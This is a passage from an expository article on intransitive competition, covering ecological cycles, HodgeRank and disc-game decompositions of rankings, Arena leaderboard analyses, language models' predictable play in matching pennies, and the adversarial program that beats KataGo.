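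B comes out ahead of A because C often captures B's patches before A arrives, but rarely captures A's. Ulrich and colleagues therefore recommend measuring intransitivity in both tables.

The method detected cycles in their benchmark tests, but they found strong hierarchies among flies that breed in dead slugs and among the wasps that parasitise those flies. Rawson, Colles and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanisms of biodiversity between Campylobacter sequence types*, applied a version of the method to 20 strains of *Campylobacter* bacteria, using weekly swabs from a flock of chickens over 51 weeks. They estimated 125 circular triads among the 1,140 possible triples, or 11%. Deciding each pair by coin flip would give 285 on average, and none of their 100,000 random tables had fewer than 196. They filled in results at random for pairs of strains that had never been present at the same time, which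 probably added cycles.

### The dispute over plant communities

Soliveres and colleagues (2015), in *Intransitive competition is widespread in plant communities and maintains their species richness*, used two large sets of abundance data, one from drylands and one from agricultural grasslands. They inferred cycles at more than 65% of sites, and sites with more intransitivity tended to have more species. Intransitivity was higher in drier places and lower where people used the land intensively.

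Two years later, *Intransitivity is infrequent and fails to promote annual plant coexistence* (Godoy, Stouffer and colleagues, 2017) reported a field experiment with 18 annual plants in California. The researchers sowed each species among different densities of each competitor and measured how much its seed production fell. From this they calculated which species in each pair would displace the other if the two had no niche differences. By this measure, 126 of the 816 possible triplets (15.4%) were cyclic. When they predicted outcomes with niche differences included, and left out pairs that could coexist, 18.9% of triplets were cyclic. Both percentages are significantly below the 25% expected if a coin flip decided the winner of each pair.

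The lowest rates come from bacterial communities in the laboratory, where researchers can grow the species in pairs. *Emergent coexistence* cites experiments in which 0 to 0.3% of triplets were cyclic.

| Community | Source of the table | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Dryland and grassland plants | Inferred from abundances | At more than 65% of sites |
| 18 annual plants | Competition measured in field plots | 15.4% or 18.9% of triplets |
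| 20 *Campylobacter* strains | Inferred from weekly samples | About 11% of triplets |
| Laboratory bacteria | Pairs grown together | 0 to 0.3% of triplets |
| 30 bryozoan assemblages | Observed overgrowth | Few or none |

The first two rows conflict less than they seem to, because one counts sites and the other counts triplets. A site with five species has ten triplets. If each triplet independently had a 15% chance of being cyclic, about 80% of such sites would have at least one cycle. The 65% figure is therefore compatible with the rate Godoy and colleagues measured, if one cycle is enough for a site to count. At the laboratory rate of 0.3%, only about 3% of five-species sites would have a cycle.

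Godoy and colleagues raise a more serious objection, that the inference leaves out niche differences within a site. Suppose plants A, B and C share a field equally because their roots reach different depths. If they all used the same soil, A would beat B and C, and B would beat C. The patch model doesn't include soil depth, so it can produce equal shares only if every contest is exactly even or the three species form a cycle with the same win rate at each step. Niche differences can therefore appear as cycles in the results. Ulrich and colleagues' method can use environmental data to adjust for differences between sites, but this doesn't remove niche differences between plants at the same site.

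The field experiment may instead have underestimated how common cycles are. It took place in a single year on fairly uniform ground, and Godoy and colleagues acknowledge that cycles are more likely when more factors limit growth. In *The dimensionality of plant–plant competition*, Stouffer, Godoy and colleagues (2026) later analysed 12 sets of plant data and found mixed evidence. They split the effect of species $j$ on species $i$ into dimensions, each of which multiplies how sensitive $i$ is by how strongly $j$ affects its neighbours. One dimension explained an average of 86.7% of the variation in these effects, ranging from 59.6% to 99.3%.

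This leaves limited room for cycles. Godoy and colleagues compared the competitive strength $\kappa$ of two species with the formula

$$\frac{\kappa_j}{\kappa_i}=\frac{\eta_j-1}{\eta_i-1}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{ij}\,\alpha_{ii}}{\alpha_{ji}\,\alpha_{jj}}}$$

where $\eta_i$ measures how many seeds species $i$ produces without neighbours, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is how strongly species $j$ reduces that number. If a single dimension explained everything, $\alpha_{ij}$ would be proportional to $r_i e_j$, where $r_i$ is the sensitivity of $i$ and $e_j$ the strength of $j$. The formula would then reduce to one score per species, $(\eta_i-1)/r_i$, and no cycle could occur. The unexplained variation can still produce cycles, especially among closely matched species. Stouffer and colleagues also found that changes in the environment reshuffled which species were strong competitors, so a varied landscape might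 have more cycles than a uniform plot.

The method probably explains much of the disagreement, but the studies also differ in their species, their environments and what they counted as a cycle. To isolate the method's effect, researchers would have to infer a table from abundances and measure the contests in the same community. Proponents have continued to defend inference from abundances. Ulrich et al. (2018) concluded from further plant data that abundances can reveal competitive outcomes and that cycles might be a strong force in plant communities. But Soliveres and Allan (2018), in *Special Feature*, wrote that ecologists should keep investigating how general or important intransitive competition is.

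Direct contests are currently the best check on an inferred cycle. *Inferring competitive outcomes, ranks and intransitivity* (2020) compared several methods and concluded that detecting cycles reliably requires first getting the outcome of each pair right, especially for similar competitors. If a statistical model has only predicted the result of a matchup between AI models, evaluators would need to run that matchup before treating it as part of a cycle.

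The 25% benchmark, which Godoy and colleagues themselves call debatable, can't settle the dispute either. For an inferred table, a better null model would simulate communities with a strict hierarchy and niche differences, generate abundances from them, and run the same inference on those abundances. If the inference found cycles at 65% of the simulated sites, the same figure from real sites would not be evidence of cycles.

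### Ants whose rankings depend on a fly

Even a directly observed table may be incomplete, because a third species can change which of two species wins. In *Higher-Order Interactions Can Promote Coexistence by Rewiring Intransitivities Into Competitive Networks*, Hajian-Forooshani, Perfecto and colleagues (2026) studied ants on 118 citrus trees in Puerto Rico. Once a month for about two years, they put five tuna baits on each tree and checked them after 5 to 10 minutes and again after 45 to 60. For each pair of ant species, they calculated how often one had replaced the other.

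The results formed a strict hierarchy. The fire ant *Solenopsis* ranked first, followed by *Wasmannia*, *Technomyrmex*, *Monomorium* and a group of rarer species. A simulation based on these results predicted that *Solenopsis* would take over completely, but on the real farm it shared the trees with the others.

Hajian-Forooshani and colleagues attribute the difference to parasitic flies that attack *Solenopsis*. They filmed separate baits on the ground and saw *Solenopsis* numbers drop abruptly when the flies arrived, which let other ants move back in. The flies typically took more than an hour to appear, but the tuna baits were last checked within an hour, so they mostly showed how *Solenopsis* competes without the flies.

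To model the flies, Hajian-Forooshani and colleagues made *Solenopsis* both easier to displace and worse at displacing others, then gradually increased the effect. *Monomorium* overtook *Solenopsis* first. *Solenopsis* still beat *Wasmannia*, and *Wasmannia* still beat *Monomorium*, so the three formed a cycle. *Technomyrmex* overtook *Solenopsis* next, which removed one cycle and created another. Once *Wasmannia* also overtook *Solenopsis*, all the cycles disappeared, leaving a new hierarchy with *Wasmannia* on top. Cycles existed only when the flies had an intermediate effect.

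In a spatial simulation, *Solenopsis*, *Wasmannia* and *Monomorium* could coexist indefinitely through their cycle, but only if the flies' effect was somewhat stronger than it needed to be for the cycle to appear in the table. If the effect was stronger still, *Monomorium* died out.

The flies' influence on *Solenopsis* is well supported, but the cycles are a prediction. Hajian-Forooshani and colleagues couldn't systematically measure the flies' effect on the trees, so they tried a range of strengths. Their filmed baits do show that a result between two species may not hold when a third is present. Similarly, AI agents' results in two-player tests may not predict what happens when several interact.

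### Coexistence without cycles

Soliveres and colleagues found more species where they inferred more cycles, but Godoy and colleagues found little sign that cycles allowed species to coexist. Godoy and colleagues calculated the expected outcome for all 261,972 possible groups of three or more of their 18 species. Every species could persist at a positive abundance in only 13 groups. Only four of those groups were stable, and one of the four contained a cycle. When they removed niche differences from the model, no group could coexist, even those with a cycle. They suggest that the cycles were too uneven to stabilise coexistence. A cycle is most stabilising when each species beats the next by a similar margin, but in their data the ratio of competitive strengths ranged from 1.03 for the closest pair to about 65,000 for the most unequal.

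Species that can't coexist in pairs may also coexist in a larger group without any cycle. In an invented example, three species, X, Y and Z, have abundances $x$, $y$ and $z$, each measured relative to what that species would reach alone. A species grows when its expression below is positive and shrinks when that expression is negative.

- X: $1-x-0.6y-0.1z$
- Y: $1-y-0.3x-0.1z$
- Z: $1-z-1.2x-0.1y$

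If X and Z are alone together, X drives Z out, because Z's expression is about 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 when $x$ is close to 1 and Z is rare. Adding Y reduces X enough for Z to survive, and the three settle at about 0.47, 0.82 and 0.35. Y competes with Z directly, but it helps Z more by suppressing Z's stronger competitor. There is no cycle, because X driving out Z is the only exclusion.

*Emergent coexistence* shows that the same thing happens on a larger scale. Its simulations started with 80 species and random interactions, and kept the stable communities left after some species died out. In a surviving community of ten species, up to 60% of the pairs were unable to coexist on their own. The share was similar in laboratory communities. When the simulated interactions were random, the share of cyclic triplets approached 25% as communities grew. When the interactions had some hierarchy, cycles were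 much rarer, but the species coexisted about as well.

These indirect effects also make it hard to predict a community from its pairs. In the simulated communities that contained such incompatible pairs, about half of the net effects between species were positive, meaning that species often ended up helping their competitors. Predictions can also magnify measurement errors. The condition number describes how large this magnification can be, with 1 meaning none. When the measured interactions had errors of about 10%, only about half of the groups predicted to coexist did so at a condition number of 5, and about 15% did at 20.

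A hierarchy can even make a community more stable. Koch and colleagues used their bryozoan data to model whether each assemblage would return to equilibrium after a small disturbance. None of the 30 would, but shuffling the interaction strengths, which broke up the hierarchy, made them even less stable. When two species compete, a drop in one lets the other grow, which pushes the first down further. The strength of this feedback depends on the product of their effects on each other. A hierarchy keeps these products small by pairing strong effects with weak ones. For example, effects of 0.9 and 0.1 have a product of 0.09, while two effects of 0.5 have a product of 0.25.

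## Measuring how much one score leaves out

Stouffer and colleagues asked how much of the competition between plants a single dimension explains. You can do the same for a leaderboard by fitting one score per model and measuring how much of the variation in the pairwise results the scores leave unexplained. Unlike a count of triads, this measure uses the margins of victory as well as the winners.

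### Splitting the log-odds into scores and a remainder

The standard method comes from Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, who adapted it from a branch of geometry. In the published version Jiang and colleagues call it HodgeRank. It splits each pair's log-odds into a difference of scores and a remainder:

$$\ell_{ij}=(s_i-s_j)+c_{ij}$$

The scores are the ones that make the sum of the squared remainders as small as possible. When every pair has met and counts equally, there is a simple formula for them, which Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give as

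$$s_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \ell_{ij}$$

A model's score is the sum of its log-odds against all its opponents, divided by the number of models. In the invented table, A's log-odds are 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and −0.4, so its score is 3.2/5 = 0.64. The other scores are 0.32 for B, −0.08 for C, −0.40 for E and −0.48 for D. The order matches the Bradley-Terry ranking in the first section, and the two sets of scores agree to within about 10 points on the chess scale. Xing shows that the two methods converge as the log-odds get smaller.

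| Pair | Log-odds | Score difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| A–C | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| A–D | 1.6 | 1.12 | 0.48 |
| A–E | −0.4 | 1.04 | −1.44 |
| B–C | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B–D | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B–E | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| C–D | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| C–E | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| D–E | 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.48 |

A score difference of 1.04 means that A should beat E 74% of the time, but the table has 40%.

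Each model's remainders add up to zero. A, for example, has 0.48 against each of B, C and D and −1.44 against E. If a model's remainders added up to more than zero, raising its score would reduce the sum of the squared remainders, so the scores wouldn't be the best fit. Because they add up to zero, the remainders can be treated as flows around loops. A flow of 0.48 runs from A to each of B, C and D and on to E, and the combined 1.44 runs from E back to A. These three loops are the circular triads of the invented table.

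The squares of the two parts also add up, as in Pythagoras's theorem. The squared log-odds total 8.00, with 4.544 from the score differences and 3.456 from the remainder. The cyclic share is 3.456/8.00, or 43%.

### Finding the pair responsible

The pair A–E has the largest remainder, and its square makes up 60% of the sum of squared remainders. Six other pairs also have remainders, because the fit spreads the discrepancy over A's and E's other matchups.

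The spreading can be undone by leaving out one pair at a time and comparing its result with a prediction from the remaining pairs. In a complete, equally weighted table, the difference equals the pair's remainder divided by 1 − 2/n, so the scores don't need to be refitted. For A–E this is −1.44/0.6 = −2.4, the difference between the observed log-odds of −0.4 and the 2.0 predicted from the other nine results. Leaving out A–E removes the whole cyclic part, while leaving out A–B only reduces it from 3.456 to 3.072.

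One can also minimise the sum of the absolute remainders instead of the sum of their squares, which Jiang and colleagues recommend when a few results may be far off. For the invented table, this gives nine remainders of exactly zero and one of −2.4. It works well here because only one result is far off. If many pairs each depart a little from the scores, no single pair will stand out under either method.

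### Missing pairs and uneven votes

Real tables have gaps, and some pairs have far more votes than others. The analyst then minimises a weighted sum over the pairs that have met,

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j-\ell_{ij})^2$$

where $w_{ij}$ is usually the number of votes. This is an ordinary regression problem, so it stays easy for hundreds of models, unlike the search for the fewest results to reverse. A pair in which one model won every time needs a correction first, since its log-odds are infinite. Xing adds half a win to each side, which turns 20 wins to 0 into log-odds of about 3.7.

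When some pairs of models have not been compared, the remainder has two parts. One circulates around triangles, which are sets of three models that have all been compared with each other. The other circulates only around longer loops. For example, if six models form a ring and each has been compared only with its two neighbours, there are no triangles, but the log-odds around the ring may still not add up to zero. Jiang and colleagues loosely suggest that a large triangular part makes the order of closely ranked competitors unreliable but leaves the broad order sound, and that the other part indicates a larger-scale problem.

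That reading can mislead, because the split mostly reflects which pairs have been compared. When every pair has been compared, the remainder is always entirely triangular. In the invented table, the whole 43% would therefore count as local, even though it comes from an upset between the top model and one of the bottom two.

### Subtracting the share that noise creates

Chance alone produces some remainder even when one score per model is exactly right. The variance of a pair's log-odds is roughly $1/(Np(1-p))$, where $N$ is the number of decisive comparisons and $p$ the win rate. Over the ten pairs of the invented table, with 200 comparisons each, this adds up to about 0.245. Noise falls on the two parts in proportion to their degrees of freedom, and six of the ten belong to loops, so about 0.147 of it ends up in the cyclic part. Subtracting the noise from both totals gives

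$$\frac{3.456-0.147}{8.00-0.245}\approx 43\%$$

so the correction hardly matters. With 20 comparisons per pair and the same win rates, the noise would be ten times as large and the corrected share would be 36%. An additive table of similar size, with no real misfit, would show a cyclic share of about 11% from noise alone.

When votes are uneven, simulation is safer than this formula. For Arena, the share is 4.2% in the real votes and averages 2.5% in Xing's simulated tables. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is a better estimate of the structure in the votes.

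The information lost per comparison supports the same conclusion. The best scores for Arena lose 0.0034 bits per comparison before correcting for noise and 0.0013 bits, the figure reported earlier, after it, so about 60% of the apparent misfit was noise. The scores for the invented table lose about 0.057 bits per comparison, roughly forty times Arena's corrected figure. For nearly even matchups, the loss in nats is about one eighth of the average squared remainder.

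### Why shares from different tables are hard to compare

The denominator of a cyclic share depends on which models are in the table. Suppose a very weak model, F, joins the invented table and loses between 95% and 99% of its comparisons with each of the others, at rates that fit the nine regular results perfectly. The total of the squared log-odds rises from 8.00 to 85.64, while the cyclic part rises only from 3.456 to 3.84. The share drops from 43% to 4.5%, even though E still beats A 60% of the time and all three circular triads remain.

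So I wouldn't read much into how Arena's 4.2% compares with another leaderboard's figure. A leaderboard that keeps old, weak models tends to show a lower cyclic share than one that lists only the latest releases. The share can also be misleadingly high when models are nearly equal. If each of three models beats the next in a circle 52% of the time, the cyclic share is 100%, though nobody choosing between them would notice. Printing the typical remainder in log-odds beside the share helps, as does repeating the calculation for the top models only.

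The cyclic share also depends on how each comparison is expressed as a number. Jiang and colleagues allow several inputs besides log-odds, including +1 for the preferred item and −1 for the other. With that input, a perfect order of five models has a cyclic share of 20%, and the share approaches a third as the number of models grows. One score per model can't reproduce these inputs because the gap between every pair of scores would have to be the same size. Log-odds avoid this problem, since a table that fits Bradley-Terry exactly has a cyclic share of zero.

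### A large share without any cycle

Even with log-odds, the cyclic share measures departures from additivity, which needn't involve a cycle. Xing's three items from the first section show how far apart the two can be. In general form, X has log-odds of $e$ over Y and $e$ over Z, while Y has $5e$ over Z. Each score is a row sum divided by three:

- X: $(e+e)/3=0.67e$
- Y: $(-e+5e)/3=1.33e$
- Z: $(-e-5e)/3=-2e$

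Y ranks first, although X beats both of the others. The squared log-odds total $27e^2$ and the cyclic part is $8.33e^2$, so the cyclic share of the total is 31% whatever the value of $e$. The word "cyclic" is misleading here, because the three don't form a cycle.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, study a family of such cases. Player 1 beats both of the others with probability $\gamma$, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability $\delta$. Both probabilities are above one half, so the order is always 1, 2, 3. But when every pair plays equally often, the Elo fit ranks players by total wins, and player 2 has more wins than player 1 whenever $\delta > 3\gamma-1$. If player 1 wins 60% of the time, player 2 ranks first if it beats player 3 more than 80% of the time. If player 1 wins at least two thirds of the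 time, the reversal can't happen.

To separate this failure from a real cycle, Bertrand and colleagues use what they call a disc game, in which each competitor has two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and the log-odds are

$$\ell_{ij}=u_iv_j-v_iu_j$$

If every $v$ is 1, this is Bradley-Terry. If the $v$'s are positive but unequal, the formula can be rewritten as $v_iv_j(u_i/v_i-u_j/v_j)$. The ratio $u/v$ then puts the competitors in a consistent order, and the product $v_iv_j$ only makes a result more or less lopsided. These numbers reproduce Xing's example exactly:

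| Item | $u$ | $v$ | $u/v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $e$ | 0.2 | $5e$ |
| Y | $5e$ | 2 | $2.5e$ |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The ratios put X first, as they should. X has a small $v$, which makes all its wins narrow.

A cycle can occur only if some competitors have positive $v$ and others have negative $v$. If each competitor is plotted as a point $(u,v)$, the results form a loop through all the competitors when the points surround the origin, and a consistent order when the origin lies outside them. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, apart from borderline cases, every disc game has either such a loop or a consistent order.

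They also prove that any complete table of finite log-odds is a sum of disc games, at most one of which has a consistent order. They propose extracting the largest component and checking whether it is transitive or cyclic. They applied this to games between humans and between bots, including chess and StarCraft II, and predicted matchups better than Elo did. The title's claim that real games are transitive is best read as a claim about the largest component, though, because if that component is transitive, their theorem implies that all the others are cyclic.

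In the invented table, the largest disc accounts for 90% of the squared log-odds. It predicts all ten winners correctly, including E over A with a fitted win rate of 52%, while the single scores got two wrong. This disc has a loop, so the method classes the table as mainly cyclic, even though nine of its ten results fit one order. That classification depends on the fitted 52% win rate for E over A.

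### Models with more than one number per competitor

Multidimensional Elo, from Balduzzi and colleagues, keeps the ordinary rating and adds a disc game for the remainder. With two extra numbers, $a$ and $b$, per competitor, the formula is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j+a_ib_j-b_ia_j)}}$$

where $r$ is the rating. Swapping $i$ and $j$ reverses the sign of everything in the inner brackets, so the two win probabilities always add up to 1. The following values reproduce the invented table exactly (other values would do as well):

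| Model | $r$ | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.32 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | −0.08 | 0 | 0.4 |
| D | −0.48 | 0 | 0.4 |
| E | −0.40 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

For A against E, the ratings contribute 1.04 and the extra numbers contribute 1.2 × (−1.2) − 0 × (−1.2) = −1.44, for a total of −0.4. B, C and D have the same extra numbers, so these cancel when the three are compared with each other, and only the ratings matter. If the remainder is more complicated, the analyst can add more pairs of numbers.

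The earlier, related blade-chest model gives each competitor a list of attacking strengths and a list of weak spots. A competitor gains an advantage when its strengths match its opponent's weak spots. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) extends the model so that it also learns from the data how the different strengths interact.

The clustered baseball model from Spearing and colleagues attaches its adjustments to pairs of teams instead of individual teams. It sets some of these adjustments to zero and lets teams of indistinguishable strength share a skill level. For the invented table, a single adjustment of −2.4 for A against E would be enough, whereas multidimensional Elo adds two numbers for each of the five models. The single adjustment also shows directly which result is odd. Multidimensional Elo should do better when a matchup effect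 follows from a general trait, such as a playing style that works well against a whole class of opponents.

Lee and Chen don't fix the number of dimensions in advance. They fit the full table of log-odds under a penalty that favours tables made of a few large components but still allows many weak ones. This fit has a single best solution, which isn't guaranteed with the blade-chest fit, and it works when most pairs have never met. It outperformed Bradley-Terry on StarCraft II and performed about as well on professional tennis, where a single ranking is closer to adequate.

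Balduzzi and colleagues tested their method on Go, using published win rates for seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival program called Zen. Three of the eight programs formed a cycle.

| Matchup | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) beats AlphaGo (policy network) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy network) beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo (value network) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

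Elo picked the wrong winner in two of the three matchups. Over all eight programs, the typical error in a win rate fell from about 11 percentage points with Elo to about 5 with the second model, and the log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most, fell from 1.41 to 1.27. The cycle is large, but these figures may overstate the improvement, because both models were scored on the same win rates they were fitted to, and the second model had sixteen more parameters with which to fit 28 matchups.

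### Why held-out comparisons decide

A model with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits its own data better, because it can also fit the noise. With the extra numbers, the invented table has nine free quantities to match ten results (if each extra column must add up to zero), so a good fit to those results would prove very little. If the extra numbers describe something real, they should also predict comparisons left out of the fit.

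Holding out a random fifth of the votes tests whether a matchup effect repeats. Holding out every vote between certain pairs of models is a harder test, because the statistical model must predict a matchup it has never seen from the two competitors' other results. An adjustment for A against E alone can pass the first test but can't help with the second. Holding out the latest votes tests whether the effect lasts.

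Average accuracy can also hide the matchups that matter. Duan and colleagues give a toy example with five players and eight matchups, in which a transitive model gets two of the eight winners wrong. Its accuracy is 64.6%, compared with 66.7% for a model that gets them all right. The gap is small because the two matchups contain only 6 of the 96 games. It makes sense to report the error separately for the pairs where the two models disagree, and to give those pairs enough comparisons. (In the toy example each was decided 2–1, which could easily be luck.)

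### Related models on Arena

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran the largest held-out test on an AI leaderboard in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They were looking for a particular departure from additivity. When two options are nearly the same, people compare them on the few details that differ, and the better one wins more often than its general appeal would suggest. When the options are very different, the choice depends more on taste. Economists have known about this problem since 1960, when Gerard Debreu illustrated it with two recordings of the same piece of music.

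Language models come in families of near-copies, so Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the score difference by a factor that depended on how two models were related:

$$\ell_{ij}=k_{ij}(s_i-s_j)$$

Unrelated models had a factor of 1. The estimated factor was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. A factor of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

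The effect for versions drops to 1.19 if each tie counts as half a win, and it is estimated from only 17 pairs. The estimates for sizes and labs come from more pairs. A smaller set of votes from 2025 shows effects in the same direction for all three.

Like uneven attention on its own, this pattern can't create a cycle. The results are again transitive but not additive. The pattern also conflicts with the simplest version of Xing's explanation, in which pairs that are hard to tell apart should get less decisive votes. Versions of the same model did tie more often than unrelated models (44% of votes against 35%), but when voters picked a winner, they agreed more than the scores predicted.

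Correcting for family relationships between models barely changed the leaderboard. Scores moved by 2.2 Elo points on average and 8 at most, no model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped order. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and those votes largely determine the scores.

Bakshi and colleagues also tested more flexible models on held-out votes, including a relative of the blade-chest model that can represent cycles. Bradley-Terry, extended to allow for ties, had a log loss of about 1.05 nats per vote (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The flexible models lowered this by at most 0.0002 nats, and did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairs absent from the training data. The family correction lowered the loss by about 0.001 nats on randomly held-out votes, but nearly all of that came from predicting ties.

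A more flexible model had little room to improve on a single score. Xing's corrected misfit is 0.0013 bits, or about 0.9 thousandths of a nat, measured over an overlapping period of Arena's history but on a smaller sample without ties. If stable cycles existed among these models, their effect on the pooled votes was too small for a general-purpose model to learn. Both studies could still have missed a strong effect in one rarely sampled matchup.

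The simplest way for a lab to find out whether its new version beats the old one is to compare the two directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many the lab collected.

### Where cycles occur in real games

Overall figures like these don't show whether the misfit lies among strong competitors or weak ones. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that many games are shaped like a spinning top, narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, if height stands for strength and width for the amount of cycling at that strength. There are many ways to play moderately well, each with its own weaknesses, but few ways to play almost perfectly or to lose every time.

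To measure the width, they sorted about 1,000 agents per game into layers. The first layer contains the agents in a mixture that no single opponent beats on average. They then removed those agents and repeated the process on the rest to find each later layer. A layer with one agent has a clear winner at that level, while a large layer contains many agents, none of which beats all the others. In nine real games, the largest layers were at middling skill. In the invented table, the largest layer is instead the first, which contains A, B and E. C forms the second layer and D the third.

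*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same bulge in one billion games between human players. Layer size and the number of three-way cycles both peaked in the middle of the rating scale, where most players are rated (about 1300 to 1700). The paper suggests that cycles partly explain why it is hard to improve beyond that level. Crowding may explain some of the overlap, because having many nearly equal players gives close results more chances to form a cycle.

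Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide their troops between several battlefields, doesn't have this shape, because every division loses to some other division. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) also distinguishes board games such as Hex from the league of agents that DeepMind trained to play StarCraft II. The number of intransitive relations was strongly correlated with an agent's strength in the league, but not in Hex.

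The spinning top's narrow tip depends on near-perfect play being possible. A flawless tic-tac-toe player never loses, so it can't be part of a cycle. Today's language models are probably far from perfect on open-ended tasks, so the highest-ranked models on a leaderboard may well be in the wide part of the top.

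## Finding the opponent that beats a top-ranked model

If today's best language models are in the wide part of the spinning top, each of them probably loses to some opponent, and you can't identify that opponent from an average rating. Model A leads the invented table with an average win rate of 67%, but it loses to fourth-placed E.

### Worst matchup and exploitability

A model's worst matchup is the opponent in the table against which it does worst, along with its win rate there.

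| Model | Average win rate | Worst matchup |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | E, 40% |
| B | 59% | A, 31% |
| C | 48% | A, 23% |
| E | 39% | B, 23% |
| D | 37% | A, 17% |

Exploitability covers every possible opponent, including ones that nobody has built yet. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, define it as how much the best possible opponent gains beyond the result that perfect play would guarantee. In a game with no draws, where the players take turns at each side, perfect play guarantees a 50% win rate. The exploitability of model $i$ is then

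$$\max_{o}\,P(o \text{ beats } i)-\tfrac12$$

where $o$ ranges over all possible opponents. Nobody can try them all in a game as large as Go, but any single opponent gives a lower bound. E beats A 60% of the time, so A's exploitability is at least 10 percentage points. An opponent trained specifically against A might do better.

A model's average win rate hardly limits how bad its worst matchup can be. A could lose every game to E and still average 67% by winning 90% of its games against the others. In a larger field, each matchup affects the average even less. A program that beats 99 opponents 99% of the time and the hundredth 3% of the time averages 98%.

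A cycle in the table may be harmless. If three models each beat the next in a circle 51% of the time, each wins 49% of games in its worst matchup. A rival who picks the right opponent therefore wins, on average, one more game in a hundred than in an even matchup.

It would be more worrying if nobody had entered E. The invented table would then be perfectly additive, with A beating every opponent at least 69% of the time. None of the tests in the earlier sections would detect a problem, even though A would lose to E if the two were compared.

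An average can hide this kind of weakness. In matching pennies, two players each pick one of two actions at the same time. One wins if the actions match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player will lose. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six language models versions of this game and varied which action the prompt listed first. In the symmetric version, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as the matching player. Each action came first half the time, so its choices averaged exactly 50–50, as theory recommends, but an opponent who knew the order could have predicted every one. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash were nearly as predictable, choosing the first-listed action in 348 to 355 of 360 replies.

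Foster also raised the matching player's prize for one outcome to eight times the base prize. Between 95 and 99.7% of the time, the models then chose the action that could win the larger prize, although the other player's prizes hadn't changed. An opponent who always chose the opposite action would earn 30 to 33% more against these models than against a player who randomised correctly. A random-number tool made the models much better at following probabilities they were given, but most remained exploitable when they had to choose the probabilities themselves.

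### The program that beats KataGo

The best-documented case of a top-ranked player with a hidden weakness against a particular opponent is KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, and the version they attacked had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days to train. It picks moves using a neural network and a search of possible continuations. The size of the search is measured in visits per move.

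Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo without search would pass in positions where the computer rules it used gave the adversary more points. The adversary won 99.9% of games after only 0.13% as much training as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

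The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program, and the adversary found a much more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture. People call this the cyclic attack because of the ring's shape, not because of any cycle in the results.

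| KataGo version | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| Repaired | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Original | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| Original | 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. A single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer with 10 million visits.

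The adversary is nevertheless a bad Go player. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The results therefore form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary chose its moves against humans as if they would play like KataGo, which may have weakened it slightly, but Wang and colleagues suspect that a better model of human play wouldn't have helped it much.

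This is consistent with the spinning-top picture, since superhuman Go may still be far from perfect Go. But beating every human doesn't guarantee that a program is near the tip.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness, although the adversary itself rarely beat programs it hadn't trained against. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people have since used the attack by hand against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

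### Attempts to repair KataGo

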